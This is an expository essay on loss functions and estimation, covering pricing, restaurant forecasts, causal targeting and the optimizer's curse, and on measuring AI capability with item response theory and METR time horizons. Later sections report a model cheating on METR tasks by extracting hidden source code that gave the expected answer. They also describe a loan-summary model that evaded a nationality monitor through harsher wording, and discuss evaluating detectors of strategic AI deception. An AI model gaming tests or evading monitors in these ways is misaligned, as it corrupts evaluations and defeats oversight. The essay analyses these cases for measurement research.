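A range avoids claiming more than the observations support, but it can be too wide to use. Without any assumption about shared mistakes, the two raters' average accuracy could be anywhere from 4 to 96 per cent. A person who needs a single number also still has to choose one from the range. If the treatment harms between 5 and 25 per cent of patients, an estimate of 15 per cent minimizes the largest possible error. If underestimating the harm is twice as bad as overestimating it by the same amount, the estimate that minimizes the largest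 possible loss rises to about 18 per cent.

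## Deriving the loss from how the estimate is used

What doctors will do with an estimate of a treatment's harm determines how much worse it is to underestimate the harm than to overestimate it. *A Model of Scientific Communication* (Andrews and Shapiro, 2022) traces this approach to Abraham Wald, who proposed in 1950 treating an estimate as a decision. On this view, a good estimate leads to a small loss when somebody acts on it.

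Andrews and Shapiro give the example of an analyst whose firm has to set a price. In simple cases, such a decision determines the loss function exactly. Suppose the firm sells θ − *r* units on average at a price of *r*, and the product costs nothing to make. Its average profit is *r*(θ − *r*), which is highest at *r* = θ/2. A firm that estimates θ as *a* will charge *a*/2, so the profit it gives up is

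θ²/4 − (*a*/2)(θ − *a*/2) = (*a* − θ)²/4

This is squared loss, up to a constant. If θ is 100 and the firm estimates 80, it charges 40 instead of 50 and makes 2,400 instead of 2,500. An estimate of 120 costs it the same amount.

The firm never sees the missing 100, because its sales vary by chance and it doesn't observe what it would have sold at a price of 50. But it is still 100 poorer on average, and this is the best reason for scoring an estimate against a value nobody can observe. Squared loss has no special status, since a different relation between price and sales would give a different formula.

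### Turning an aim into a formula

Few users of an estimate can write down their profit as a function of its error. Hennig and Kutlukaya describe choosing a loss function as translating an informal aim into mathematics. They argue that this choice cannot be calculated, because finding the best loss function by optimization would require another loss function to define "best". They call the choice subjective, meaning that no formal rule settles it. It can still rest on good reasons, and two groups of experts may have good reasons for different choices.

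Their main example is a restaurant chain that wanted to predict the turnover of new branches from six facts about each location, such as the number of people living nearby and the number of competitors. They had data on 154 existing branches. They compared five regression methods by cross-validation. One method was ordinary least squares, and the other four give unusual branches less influence. (The original study was confidential, so Hennig and Kutlukaya invented the story around it, but the rankings are real.)

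Suppose one method's estimates for two branches are off by 10,000 and 10, and another's are off by 9,990 and 20. Squared error favours the second method, although both are off by 10,010 in total. If the size of an error is the amount of money lost, absolute error seems more appropriate because it rates the two methods equally.

But a forecast that is wrong enough is useless, and then it hardly matters how wrong it is, because the company will notice within months and change its plans. Hennig and Kutlukaya therefore asked the company how large an error it could tolerate. It answered 10 per cent of the true turnover. For a turnover *y* and a forecast *a*, the loss became

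the smaller of [(*y* − *a*)/*y*]² and *c*², with *c* = 0.1

They squared the errors below the cap because the company preferred useful forecasts for many branches to nearly perfect ones for a few. A forecast that is too high can lead the company to waste money on a bad site, while one that is too low can lead it to turn down a good site. They considered whether one error was worse than the other and decided to treat them alike.

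No method came within 10 per cent for even a third of the branches, so the company raised its limit to 20 per cent. The five methods ranked as follows, with 1 the best:

| Method | Squared error | Absolute error | Relative error, capped at 10% | Relative error, capped at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Huber | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Bisquare | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| MM | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
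| Least median of squares | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Least squares falls from second place under squared error to last under the final loss. But the differences are often small. Under absolute error, the worst method's score is only 3 per cent higher than the best. Hennig and Kutlukaya give no margins of error, so some of the reversals could be due to chance.

A translation can also have unintended effects. Dividing by the true turnover favours low forecasts. If a branch's turnover is equally likely to be 80 or 120, the forecast that minimizes the expected squared relative error, without a cap, is about 92, which is below the average of 100. A company that wanted the average turnover would need to know this before adopting the formula.

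The right loss can change when the same number is used for a different purpose. Hennig and Kutlukaya point out that capping the loss may suit a prediction of how one patient will respond to a treatment, because a grossly wrong prediction is useless no matter how large the error is. An estimate of the treatment's average effect influences the care of many patients, so squared error may suit it better, since a large error may do much more harm than a moderate one.

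### Deciding yes or no

*Causal Scoring* (Fernández-Loría, 2022) distinguishes three uses of a score that describes how people respond to a treatment. The score can estimate the size of the treatment's effect on each person, rank people by that effect, or identify those for whom it is above some threshold. A score can be good for one of these purposes and poor for another.

Suppose the ten trials are uses of a procedure with success probability *p*, and a clinic gains 1 from each success and pays *t* for each use. Each use gains *p* − *t* on average, so the clinic should use the procedure if *p* is above *t*. A wrong decision loses |*p* − *t*| on average, and a right one loses nothing, however inaccurate the estimate. After seven successes, the estimates 0.700 and 0.667 lead to the same decision unless *t* lies between them. If *t* is 0.5, the two rules lead to the same decision whatever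 the number of successes.

*Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2021) applies this reasoning to companies that decide which customers should get an offer. Suppose an offer is worth sending if it raises a customer's chance of buying by more than one percentage point, and for one customer the true increase is two points. An estimate of half a point is off by only 1.5 points but would lead the company to withhold an offer it should send, whereas an estimate of nine points is off by seven and would still lead it to send the offer.

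They conclude that even a biased model can be better for decisions. To put numbers on their argument, suppose three models produce normally distributed estimates of this customer's effect:

| Model | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Mean square error | Chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 25% |
| Biased downwards | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.78 | 84% |
| Biased upwards | 5.0 | 0.5 | 9.25 | almost 0 |

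The model with the smallest mean square error makes the most mistakes, and the model with the largest makes almost none. But the upward bias helps only because this customer should get the offer. If the model overestimates everyone's effect by three points, the company will also send offers to customers whose decisions the offer doesn't change. Upward bias is useful when it mostly raises the estimates for customers with large effects, which may happen if the customers most likely to buy are also the easiest to persuade.

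Fernández-Loría and Provost also tested a model that did not estimate effects. They used data on nearly 14 million people from an advertising company that had shown ads to a random 85 per cent of them. One model estimated how much an ad would raise each person's chance of responding. The other, trained only on the 15 per cent who had not seen an ad, predicted who would respond without one. Each model was then used to choose whom to target in a separate fifth of the data, and the second did at least as well as the first at every level of spending.

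This comparison is possible because researchers can estimate a targeting policy's average result without observing what each person would have done under a different treatment. In a randomized experiment, some people happen to receive the treatment that the policy would have given them, and a suitably weighted average of their outcomes estimates how well the policy would do.

How much the distinction matters depends on where the true effects lie. Even large errors leave the decisions unchanged if most effects are far above or below the threshold. If many are close to it, small errors will reverse many decisions, but each reversal does little harm. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) gives a reason to estimate effects anyway, which is that doing so makes analysts state the assumptions under which the data can support a decision, for example that nothing unrecorded influenced both who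 received the treatment and how they fared. A model that predicts who will buy can work well for years and then fail when the likely buyers are no longer the ones who can be persuaded, and this failure may not show in its predictions of who will buy.

### Ranking the options

An error shared by every option doesn't affect their ranking. Adding ten to every estimate can greatly increase the mean squared error, but it leaves the order unchanged. *The Amenability Framework* (2025) therefore ranks people by the effect of an intervention without estimating that effect. A hospital might, for instance, rank patients by their risk of readmission and offer extra help to those at highest risk. This ranking is right if patients at higher risk also benefit more, but it can be badly wrong if the extra help would not benefit the sickest patients.

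*The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) shows that removing a bias can make a ranking worse. Online companies often want to know how a change to their website affects something slow to measure, such as long-term profit. They look for a faster measure, such as the number of orders, whose response to past changes has matched that of the slow one. Both responses come from the same customers, so their random errors are correlated, which makes the match look closer than it is. Statisticians have developed corrections that subtract this shared error.

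Suppose measure A has a true covariance of 1.0 with long-term profit across experiments, and measure B has 0.8. The shared error adds 1.0 to A and 0.4 to B, so the observed values are 2.0 and 1.2 on average. Subtracting the shared error gives the correct values on average, but it narrows the gap between them from 0.8 to 0.2 without reducing the noise from the limited number of experiments. If the difference between the observed values has a standard error of 0.4, the uncorrected ranking is right 98 per cent of the time and the corrected one 69 per cent. The corrected ranking would need sixteen times as many experiments to be right as often.

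Provenzano then simulated data that resembled a real archive of 262 experiments with 69 candidate measures. One correction was almost unbiased, with an average error of 0.006 in the estimated correlation, compared with −0.187 for the uncorrected method. But it put only 72 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with 82 per cent for the uncorrected method, and found 35 per cent of the true top five, compared with 67 per cent. Its root mean square error was also larger, at 0.263 against 0.216. Low bias therefore conflicted with good ranking here, but choosing the method with the lower mean square error would have given the better ranking.

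The choice of ranking method depends on whether a company wants a shortlist or an ordering of the whole catalogue. A milder correction put 85 per cent of pairs in the right order, better than no correction, but found only 52 per cent of the true top five.

These results depend on the archive. In the real data, the slow measure was profit during an experiment and the four weeks after it. Fast measures with more shared error also tended to follow this profit more closely, so the error contained useful information. When Provenzano removed the shared error from the simulated data, the uncorrected method's share of correctly ordered pairs fell from 82 to 60 per cent, lower than the share for most of the corrections. The methods ranked in much the same order on held-out real experiments as in the simulation, although no single difference was statistically significant.

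The best measure can also depend on the size of the next experiment. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, judge a fast measure by how closely its observed effect follows the true long-term effect, which nobody observes. This correlation is

ρ/√(1 + *N*/*V*)

where ρ is the correlation between the true effects on the two measures, *N* is the variance of the noise in the fast measure's estimated effect, and *V* is the variance of its true effects across experiments. Suppose one measure has a ρ of 0.9 and an *N*/*V* of 4, and another has 0.6 and 0.5. Their scores are 0.40 and 0.49, so the second is better. With a hundred times as many customers, *N* falls by a factor of a hundred, the scores become 0.88 and 0.60, and the first is better.

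### Why the winner disappoints

On average, the option with the highest estimate is worse than its estimate suggests, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose there are ten options whose true values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each estimate adds independent normal noise with variance 1. The estimates then have variance 2. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the highest estimate averages 1.54 × √2, or 2.18, while the true value of that option averages 1.09.

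This happens because picking the highest estimate favours data sets whose noise happened to be positive. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper, according to the blog post *The optimizer’s curse*. Their remedy, quoted in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, is to combine each estimate with a prior before choosing. In this example, that means halving every estimate, because true differences and noise contribute equally to the variance. The winner's estimate then averages 1.09, the same as its true value.

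Halving every estimate corrects the size of the winner's estimate but cannot change which option wins. When some estimates are noisier than others, shrinkage can change the winner too. In *How much do you believe your results?*, Neyman (2023) imagines trials of two thousand health programmes whose true values again have variance 1. Half the trials have noise with a standard deviation of 1, and half have a standard deviation of 3. The best guess of a programme's true value is half the result for a precise trial and a tenth of it for a noisy one, so a result of 2 from a precise trial suggests a higher true value than a result of 5 from a noisy one. The ten highest results would nearly all come from the noisy trials, but after shrinkage the top ten would almost certainly all come from the precise ones.

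If nobody knows how noisy each trial was, a higher result can suggest a lower true value. In one of Neyman's models, where the noise varies widely between trials, the estimated true value is highest, at 0.57, when the result is about 2.8. A much higher result suggests that the trial was unreliable.

The right amount of shrinkage depends on assumptions about the true values. If all ten options were worth exactly 0, the highest estimate would average 1.54, and halving it would still leave 0.77. One of Neyman's readers, Fabien Roger, tried other distributions in a simulation. The top results were worthless when extreme values were more common in the noise than in the true values, and reliable when the reverse was true. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) notes that too little shrinkage leads to overstated effects that later studies fail to reproduce,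 while too much can hide real discoveries.

Using the same data to make a decision and to measure its payoff similarly overstates the payoff. In Provenzano's real archive, the uncorrected method's score rose from 0.249 to 0.562 when success was measured on the same customers whose responses had triggered the decision. Splitting the customers at random into two groups, one for making the decision and one for measuring the payoff, removes this advantage.

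### Estimates for unknown users

A loss derived from one decision may not suit the estimate's other uses, and the person who computes the estimate can't know all of them. For example, a company may use the result of an experiment to decide whether to launch a feature and how many engineers to assign to it. Years later, an analyst may combine that result with the results of fifty other experiments.

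This is the strongest case for reporting unbiased estimates, even when a biased one would have a smaller mean square error. As with the thousand laboratories that each ran ten trials, averaging removes noise but not a shared bias, so shrinkage does the least damage when applied after averaging. Suppose twenty trials measure the same effect, each with noise of variance 1, and the true effect is 1. The average of their unbiased results needs to be shrunk by only about 5 per cent, whereas halving each result before publication would reduce the average to about 0.5. A researcher who publishes a shrunken estimate can avoid the problem by also giving the original figure and its standard error.

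The argument assumes that researchers publish all their results. If they publish only estimates above 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, the published estimates in this example will average about 2.5, so the published record is biased even though each trial was unbiased. The effect may also differ between the people in the trials and the people to whom someone later applies the average.

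Andrews and Shapiro replace Wald's single decision-maker with an audience whose members have different beliefs and aims, and who each act on the analyst's report in their own way. This changes what counts as a good report. After ten failures in ten trials, estimating the success rate as 0 or as 1/12 are very different decisions, but the two estimates are equally informative to a reader who knows which rule the analyst used and can work out the number of successes. By contrast, the positive-part James–Stein estimator gives the same estimate of zero for many samples. That may be a good decision for one user, but readers who would have used a different prior lose information.

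Reporting more than one number can serve such an audience. *Learning What to Learn* (2025) considers researchers who combine an experiment with observational data that may be biased. They can report both results, so that readers who distrust the observational data can give it less weight. *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty via Approximate Posteriors* (2026) examines reporting a whole posterior, and bounds how much readers can lose by treating an approximate posterior as exact. Neither approach helps a reader who needs one number and has no prior or loss function of their own. A familiar standard is useful to that reader because its properties are widely known.

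### Changing the loss after seeing the results

A standard loss also makes it harder to get a preferred answer by choosing a convenient formula. Hennig and Kutlukaya consider this argument legitimate but not decisive. They complain that referees demand justification for a carefully considered but unusual loss, yet accept squared error from people who gave it no thought. If there are good reasons to penalize large errors more heavily but none for a particular formula, they recommend using squared error and openly admitting that the rest of the choice was conventional.

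The restaurant chain changed its loss after seeing the results. Raising the limit from 10 to 20 per cent increased the highest number of useful forecasts by any method from 49 to 86 of the 154 branches, although the forecasts themselves were no better. It also moved the MM method from fourth place to first. Hennig and Kutlukaya defend the change because the original limit was clearly unrealistic, but they warn that the consequences of such changes are not fully understood. Statisticians can study the effects of choosing a model after seeing the data by assuming that one model is true, but this approach doesn't work for loss functions because there is no true loss function.

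The restaurant results give some idea of how much freedom the choice of loss allows. The Huber and MM methods each win under two of the four losses, and the other three methods never win. Someone who favoured Huber or MM could therefore have found a respectable loss to support it, but someone who favoured least squares could not. If two methods were equally good and four losses ranked them independently, a given method would have a 94 per cent chance of winning under at least one loss. Real losses tend to agree more often, so the chance is lower, but still more than half.

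People sometimes learn what they need only after seeing results, and this can be a good reason to change the loss. The restaurant chain learned that it had asked for more accuracy than its data could provide. A change is easier to defend when the reason concerns how the estimate will be used and would apply whichever method performed best. Publishing the results under both the old and the new loss, as Hennig and Kutlukaya did, lets readers see whether the change determined which method ranked first.

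## Judging estimates of what AI systems can do

Suppose the ten trials are ten questions put to an AI system, which answers seven correctly. If the estimand is the system's accuracy on these ten questions, it is known to be 0.7, provided the system always gives the same answers. If the estimand is accuracy on a larger population of questions from which the ten were drawn at random, it is the success rate *p*, and choosing between 0.700 and 0.667 is as hard as before. If the estimand is an ability that the answers are supposed to reveal, estimating it requires a model that connects the ability to the answers, and different models give different estimates.

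People who publish scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, rarely say which of these they mean. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that treating a score as evidence of capability assumes a *theory of capability*, an account of how a system's abilities produce its answers. They want evaluators to state that theory.

The simplest measurement model is *classical test theory*, in which the observed score equals the true score plus random error that averages zero. Under this model, it is reasonable to report the proportion of correct answers. For 700 correct answers out of 1,000, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points. But AI systems also make errors that do not average out. Rewording a question can change whether a system gets it right, and a benchmark usually contains one wording of each question, written by the same people in the same style. If that style lowers a system's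 accuracy by five points compared with its users' wordings, adding more questions in the same style will shrink the standard error but will not remove this five-point error. Testing several wordings of each question helps, although nobody knows the full range of wordings that users would produce.

Other theories divide capability into skills. The question "3 + 4 − 1", for example, requires addition and subtraction. In a *cognitive diagnostic model*, a system with both skills answers it correctly apart from occasional slips, while a system that lacks one can succeed only by guessing. The evaluator decides which skills each question requires, and this affects which skill estimates a wrong answer lowers. Jo and Wilson applied two such theories to seven open models on eight tasks. The models did badly at recommending films, and under the first theory the only possible explanation was weak social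 reasoning. The second theory also included world knowledge as a skill, attributed more of the errors to it, and gave markedly higher estimates of social reasoning from the same answers.

### Item response theory

*Item response theory* was developed for testing people, and its two-parameter model is now common in AI evaluation. Each question has a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, and each system has an ability θ. The probability of a correct answer is

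P = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half for any discrimination *a*. When ability exceeds difficulty by 1, the probability is 0.62 if *a* is 0.5, 0.73 if *a* is 1, and 0.88 if *a* is 2. A question with high discrimination therefore separates systems just above its difficulty from those just below it.

Researchers first estimate *a* and *b* for every question from the answers of many systems. They then hold these numbers fixed and look for the ability that makes a new system's answers most probable. Let *u* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives

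Σ *aⱼuⱼ* = Σ *aⱼPⱼ*(θ)

The left side adds up the discriminations of the questions the system answered correctly. The right side is the total one would expect from a system with ability θ. Here are three systems that each answer half of a four-question test correctly:

| Question | Difficulty | Discrimination | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | right | right | wrong |
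| 2 | 0 | 2 | right | wrong | right |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | wrong | wrong | right |
| Total discrimination of correct answers | | | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Estimated ability | | | 0.55 | −0.55 | 0.55 |

System A gets a higher estimate than system B because A answered question 2, which separates strong systems from weak ones, while B answered question 3, which barely separates them.

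System C gets the same estimate as A, although C solved the hardest question and missed the easiest. When systems take the same test, the difficulty of the questions they answer correctly does not affect their relative ability estimates, but it does affect how probable their pattern of answers is. C's answers are about 7.4 times less probable than A's at any level of ability, which may be a sign of a wrong answer key or a system that is not trying.

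Question difficulty matters when systems take different tests. If every question has a discrimination of 1, a system that gets half of them right has an ability of −1 if they all have difficulty −1, and 1 if they all have difficulty 1. Jo and Wilson found an example in which one model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a higher estimated ability on the task with harder questions.

The ability scale has no natural zero or unit. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) explains that one can shift or stretch the scale and adjust the question parameters to match without changing any predicted probability. For example, doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination leaves the predictions unchanged but quadruples every squared error in ability. An error of 0.5 therefore can't be interpreted until the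 scale is fixed.

When a system gets a perfect score, the likelihood keeps rising with ability, so no finite estimate maximizes it. Researchers usually add a prior to get a finite estimate. With a standard normal prior, a system that answers all four questions correctly gets an estimated ability of 1.03, but this figure depends heavily on the prior.

### Testing the estimates

Researchers can compare an estimated ability with the true one only in simulations. Takayama and Shimizu draw true abilities for 100 imaginary models, simulate the models' answers to 100 questions, and calculate the root mean square error of the estimates against the true abilities. However, the simulated answers follow the two-parameter model by construction. When the researchers applied their method to real leaderboard data, estimated abilities shifted systematically between two ways of running the same benchmark,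 so an estimated ability partly reflects the testing procedure.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used real models, so they needed an observable criterion. Their method uses the answers so far to pick the next question, choosing the one with the most Fisher information about ability, *a*²P(1 − P). For a given *a*, this is highest when the system has an even chance of answering correctly. For a system with ability 0, question 2 in the table is sixteen times as informative as question 3.

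The researchers estimated the question parameters from 102 models, then tested the method on six others, using 61 to 94 versions of each saved during training. To measure what they call validity, they compared a model's rank on one benchmark with its rank by plain accuracy on another benchmark meant to test the same capability. With ten questions per benchmark, the average difference in rank was 10.1, compared with 20.0 for an earlier method. The new method was only slightly better than another earlier method, which used 143 questions, with an average difference of 8.6 compared with 8.7.

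Their estimates also rose more steadily during training. With ten questions, the rank correlation between training progress and score was 0.76, compared with 0.48 for the earlier method. This is an improvement only if ability rises throughout training, which seems likely for most of a training run but is still an assumption, since ability cannot be observed directly.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied the two-parameter model to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks. They repeatedly chose questions using three quarters of the models and tested the choice on the rest. They say their three 25-question tests recover latent abilities, but they mainly judge the tests by how well they reproduce scores on the full benchmarks, which are observable. The root mean square errors were 0.047, 0.041 and 0.065, compared with 0.062, 0.048 and 0.067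 for randomly chosen questions.

Choosing questions adaptively helped most when few were asked. On three benchmarks, estimates from about ten adaptively chosen questions had 18 to 34 per cent less error than estimates from ten random ones. With fifty questions, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks, so it will often be enough for an evaluator who can ask that many.

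Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, asked whether a good selection of questions stays good in translation. They tested about a hundred models on mathematics questions in eleven languages and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, in seven. They used a one-parameter model with only difficulty, the two-parameter model, and a three-parameter model that also allows for guessing. Each model selected the most informative half of the questions. The criterion was again observable. They measured the rank correlation between accuracy on the selected half and accuracy on the full benchmark, for AI models that had played no part in the selection:

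| Selection method | Mathematics, same language | MMLU, same language | Mathematics, different language | MMLU, different language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One parameter | 0.972 | 1.000 | 0.949 | 0.877 |
| Two parameters | 0.953 | 0.831 | 0.962 | 0.777 |
| Three parameters | 0.951 | 0.691 | 0.959 | 0.729 |
| Random questions | about 0.96 | about 0.7 | | |

Some agreement is guaranteed, because the selected questions make up half of the full benchmark. Within the same language, the two- and three-parameter selections did no better than random ones for mathematics, and the three-parameter selection did no better than random for MMLU. Yet the models with more parameters generally fitted the answers within each language better. The median of 1.000 is remarkably high for selections of about 33 questions and needs replication. Across languages, choosing questions by their average accuracy, without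 an item response model, did about as well as the one-parameter model.

These correlations can hide large changes in the difficulty of individual questions. Dhar and colleagues found that, after allowing for the overall difficulty of each language, 48.3 per cent of the mathematics questions and 31.8 per cent of the MMLU questions were significantly harder or easier than in English. A ranking can stay the same if such changes affect most models alike, but a question that becomes harder in Swahili because of a bad translation no longer measures quite the same thing as the original.

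### METR's time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit, publishes a widely quoted estimate of AI ability that is expressed in hours. Its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the agent can work alone for two hours.

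If *t* is the human time and *h* the horizon, METR's formula can be written as

P(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

This formula resembles the two-parameter model, with log *h* as the ability and log *t* as the difficulty. But the slope β belongs to the agent rather than the task, and the difficulties come from how long humans take rather than from AI systems' answers. The formula also gives horizons for other success rates. If *h* is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the agent has an 80 per cent chance of success on tasks that take humans 1.2 hours.

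Hours are easier to understand than an arbitrary ability scale, but using them requires knowing how long the tasks take. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer in its collection, and it used estimates for the rest.

In a March analysis, METR (2026) showed how much the result also depends on the curve. Its software had been penalizing steep slopes by mistake, and correcting this lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. Even with the correction, passing more tasks can lower a model's horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of about 12 hours but failed a few very short tasks. When the analyst changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell to 9 hours. The failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, which pushed the point where it crosses 50 per cent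 towards longer tasks.

The analyst also tried other curves and tested them by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time. A curve with the same slope for every AI model predicted the omitted results best, though several others did about as well. But reasonable methods gave 50 per cent horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5. Few tasks are long enough to show where the curve should cross 50 per cent for such a capable model, so curves that cross at different points can predict the recorded results almost equally well.

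The choice of tasks mattered even more. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7, although Anthropic said it had not trained on them. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours.

In June, METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depended on how METR counted such attempts:

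| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | success within the rules |
| Leave out the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | success when the model did not cheat |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported | success by any means |

As in the cancer trial where some patients switch treatments, the analyst must first decide what quantity to estimate. A company that wants working software has good reason to count cheating as failure, since it has no use for a program that copies the expected answer. Someone studying whether models can bypass restrictions may want to count cheating as success, although finding a flaw in a test is not the same as completing 270 hours of expert work.

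Others may want to know how well the model would do if cheating were impossible, which none of the three figures measures. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure underestimates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving the attempts out overestimates its ability if it cheated mainly on tasks it could not otherwise solve. Leaving them out also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. Running the tasks again in a more secure environment would help more than any statistical adjustment.

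METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based partly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. METR also warns on its web page that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

A more recent METR figure measures the speed of progress instead of a time horizon. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR cautioned that the underlying index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the improvement.

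### Construct validity

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Accurate predictions on held-out questions do not establish construct validity, because those questions come from the same test and share its faults.

Suppose a reasoning test has 1,000 questions, and all the answers have leaked onto the internet. One system has memorized 80 per cent of the answers and cannot reason, while another has memorized nothing but can work out 80 per cent of them. Each system scores about 80 per cent on a random half of the test, and that score accurately predicts its score on the other half. On new questions, the first system would fail nearly all, while the second would still get about 80 per cent right.

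Agreement between two benchmarks is better evidence, since they may have different faults. But the four benchmarks that Hofmann and colleagues used to measure validity are all multiple choice. A model that is good at spotting implausible options could do well on all of them, so their agreement could come from a shared fault.

A method can also predict better by using information that is related to ability without being part of it. In *Latency-Response Theory Model*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) combine the correctness of a model's answers with the length of its written reasoning. They report that this predicts unseen answers better than ordinary item response theory and gives different rankings. In their data, more able models tended to write longer reasoning. Suppose the correlation between ability and reasoning length is 0.6. Before anyone looks at the answers, a model whose reasoning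 is one standard deviation longer than average has an expected ability 0.6 standard deviations above average. If it gives the same answers as a model with short reasoning, it will still get the higher estimate, though the gap shrinks as the test gets longer.

Using length in this way is sensible while the correlation holds, for the same reason that it is sensible to shrink batting averages towards the group average. But a developer could raise a model's estimated ability by training it to write longer answers, even if the answers did not improve.

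A benchmark's name can also mislead readers about what it measures. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that their eight safety benchmarks do not all measure the same property. One group mostly reflects how readily a model refuses requests. Ability on two benchmarks in this group had a correlation of about −0.7 with ability on a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refused every request would look very safe on the first two and do badly on the third. The researchers warn that their names for the three abilities only summarize statistical patterns, and that reproducing a benchmark with fewer questions does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

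Critics have raised similar objections to METR's horizons. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are too unlike real work to show much about whether AI will replace workers. METR acknowledges that software can score all of them automatically, that none involves other agents, and that few require careful use of a limited resource. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when their work is judged as a whole instead of by automatic tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's chart with records of AI use inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that the systems handle much shorter tasks in real work than the extrapolations imply.

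These objections are strong if a 12-hour horizon is taken to mean that an AI system can do a professional's 12-hour assignments. They are weaker against METR's narrower claim, which concerns self-contained tasks, mostly in software, done by someone with little prior knowledge of the project. Because a test can be valid for one claim and not for another, a claim about office work has to be tested by comparing horizons with results on office work, including projects with unclear goals and colleagues who change their minds.

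Some people would drop latent ability and judge a benchmark only by how well it predicts outcomes such as deployment failures or user satisfaction. Jo and Wilson accept that such outcomes may be the final test, but argue that a score used for scientific claims about progress still needs a stated meaning.

One can also predict outcomes without estimating an ability. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025), in *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, study *assessors*, models that predict how large another system's error will be on a particular case. These predictions can be checked against the errors that later occur. In the paper's experiments, the best way to predict squared errors was often to train the assessor on a different loss, one that levels off for large errors, and then convert its predictions into squared errors. But an assessor learns from recorded results,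 so a company that wants to give an AI system a new kind of work needs another reason to trust the prediction.

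## Judging tests for hidden dispositions and rare failures in AI systems

An evaluator can mark an AI system's answer to a mathematics question right or wrong, even though the ability behind it is hidden. But when testing for a disposition to deceive, the evaluator may not know whether a given response is deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss methods that look for signs of deception in a system's words or internal activity. To test such a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label deceptive or honest, but Smith and colleagues argue that such examples are not yet available.

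They are concerned with *strategic* deception, in which a system systematically tries to make someone believe something false in order to bring about some outcome. A false statement is not enough, because the system may be mistaken.

Wrong labels can make the worse detector look better. Suppose researchers label 100 of 200 transcripts deceptive, but in 60 of those the system was only playing a role. A detector that flags only the 40 real deceptions agrees with 140 of the 200 labels, while one that flags only the 60 role-play transcripts agrees with 160. Collecting more transcripts of the same kind would only make researchers more confident in the wrong ranking.

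### Why the labels are uncertain

Some deception involves no intention. A stick insect fools predators by its shape. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks. Smith and colleagues want examples in which an AI system deceives in the way the poker player does, but many AI examples could equally well be learned behavior like the dog's.

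A model that summarized loan applications was rewarded in training for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may only have picked up a habit of harsher wording. One way to investigate is to vary what the model's audience seems to believe and see whether the behaviour changes.

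Role play can also cause a test to count fiction as dishonesty. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and after a breach the president asks whether they are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that they were, and added stage directions about its own posture and expression. MASK would count the answer as dishonest, but the stage directions suggest that the model was writing fiction, and an actor who speaks false lines is not trying to fool the audience.

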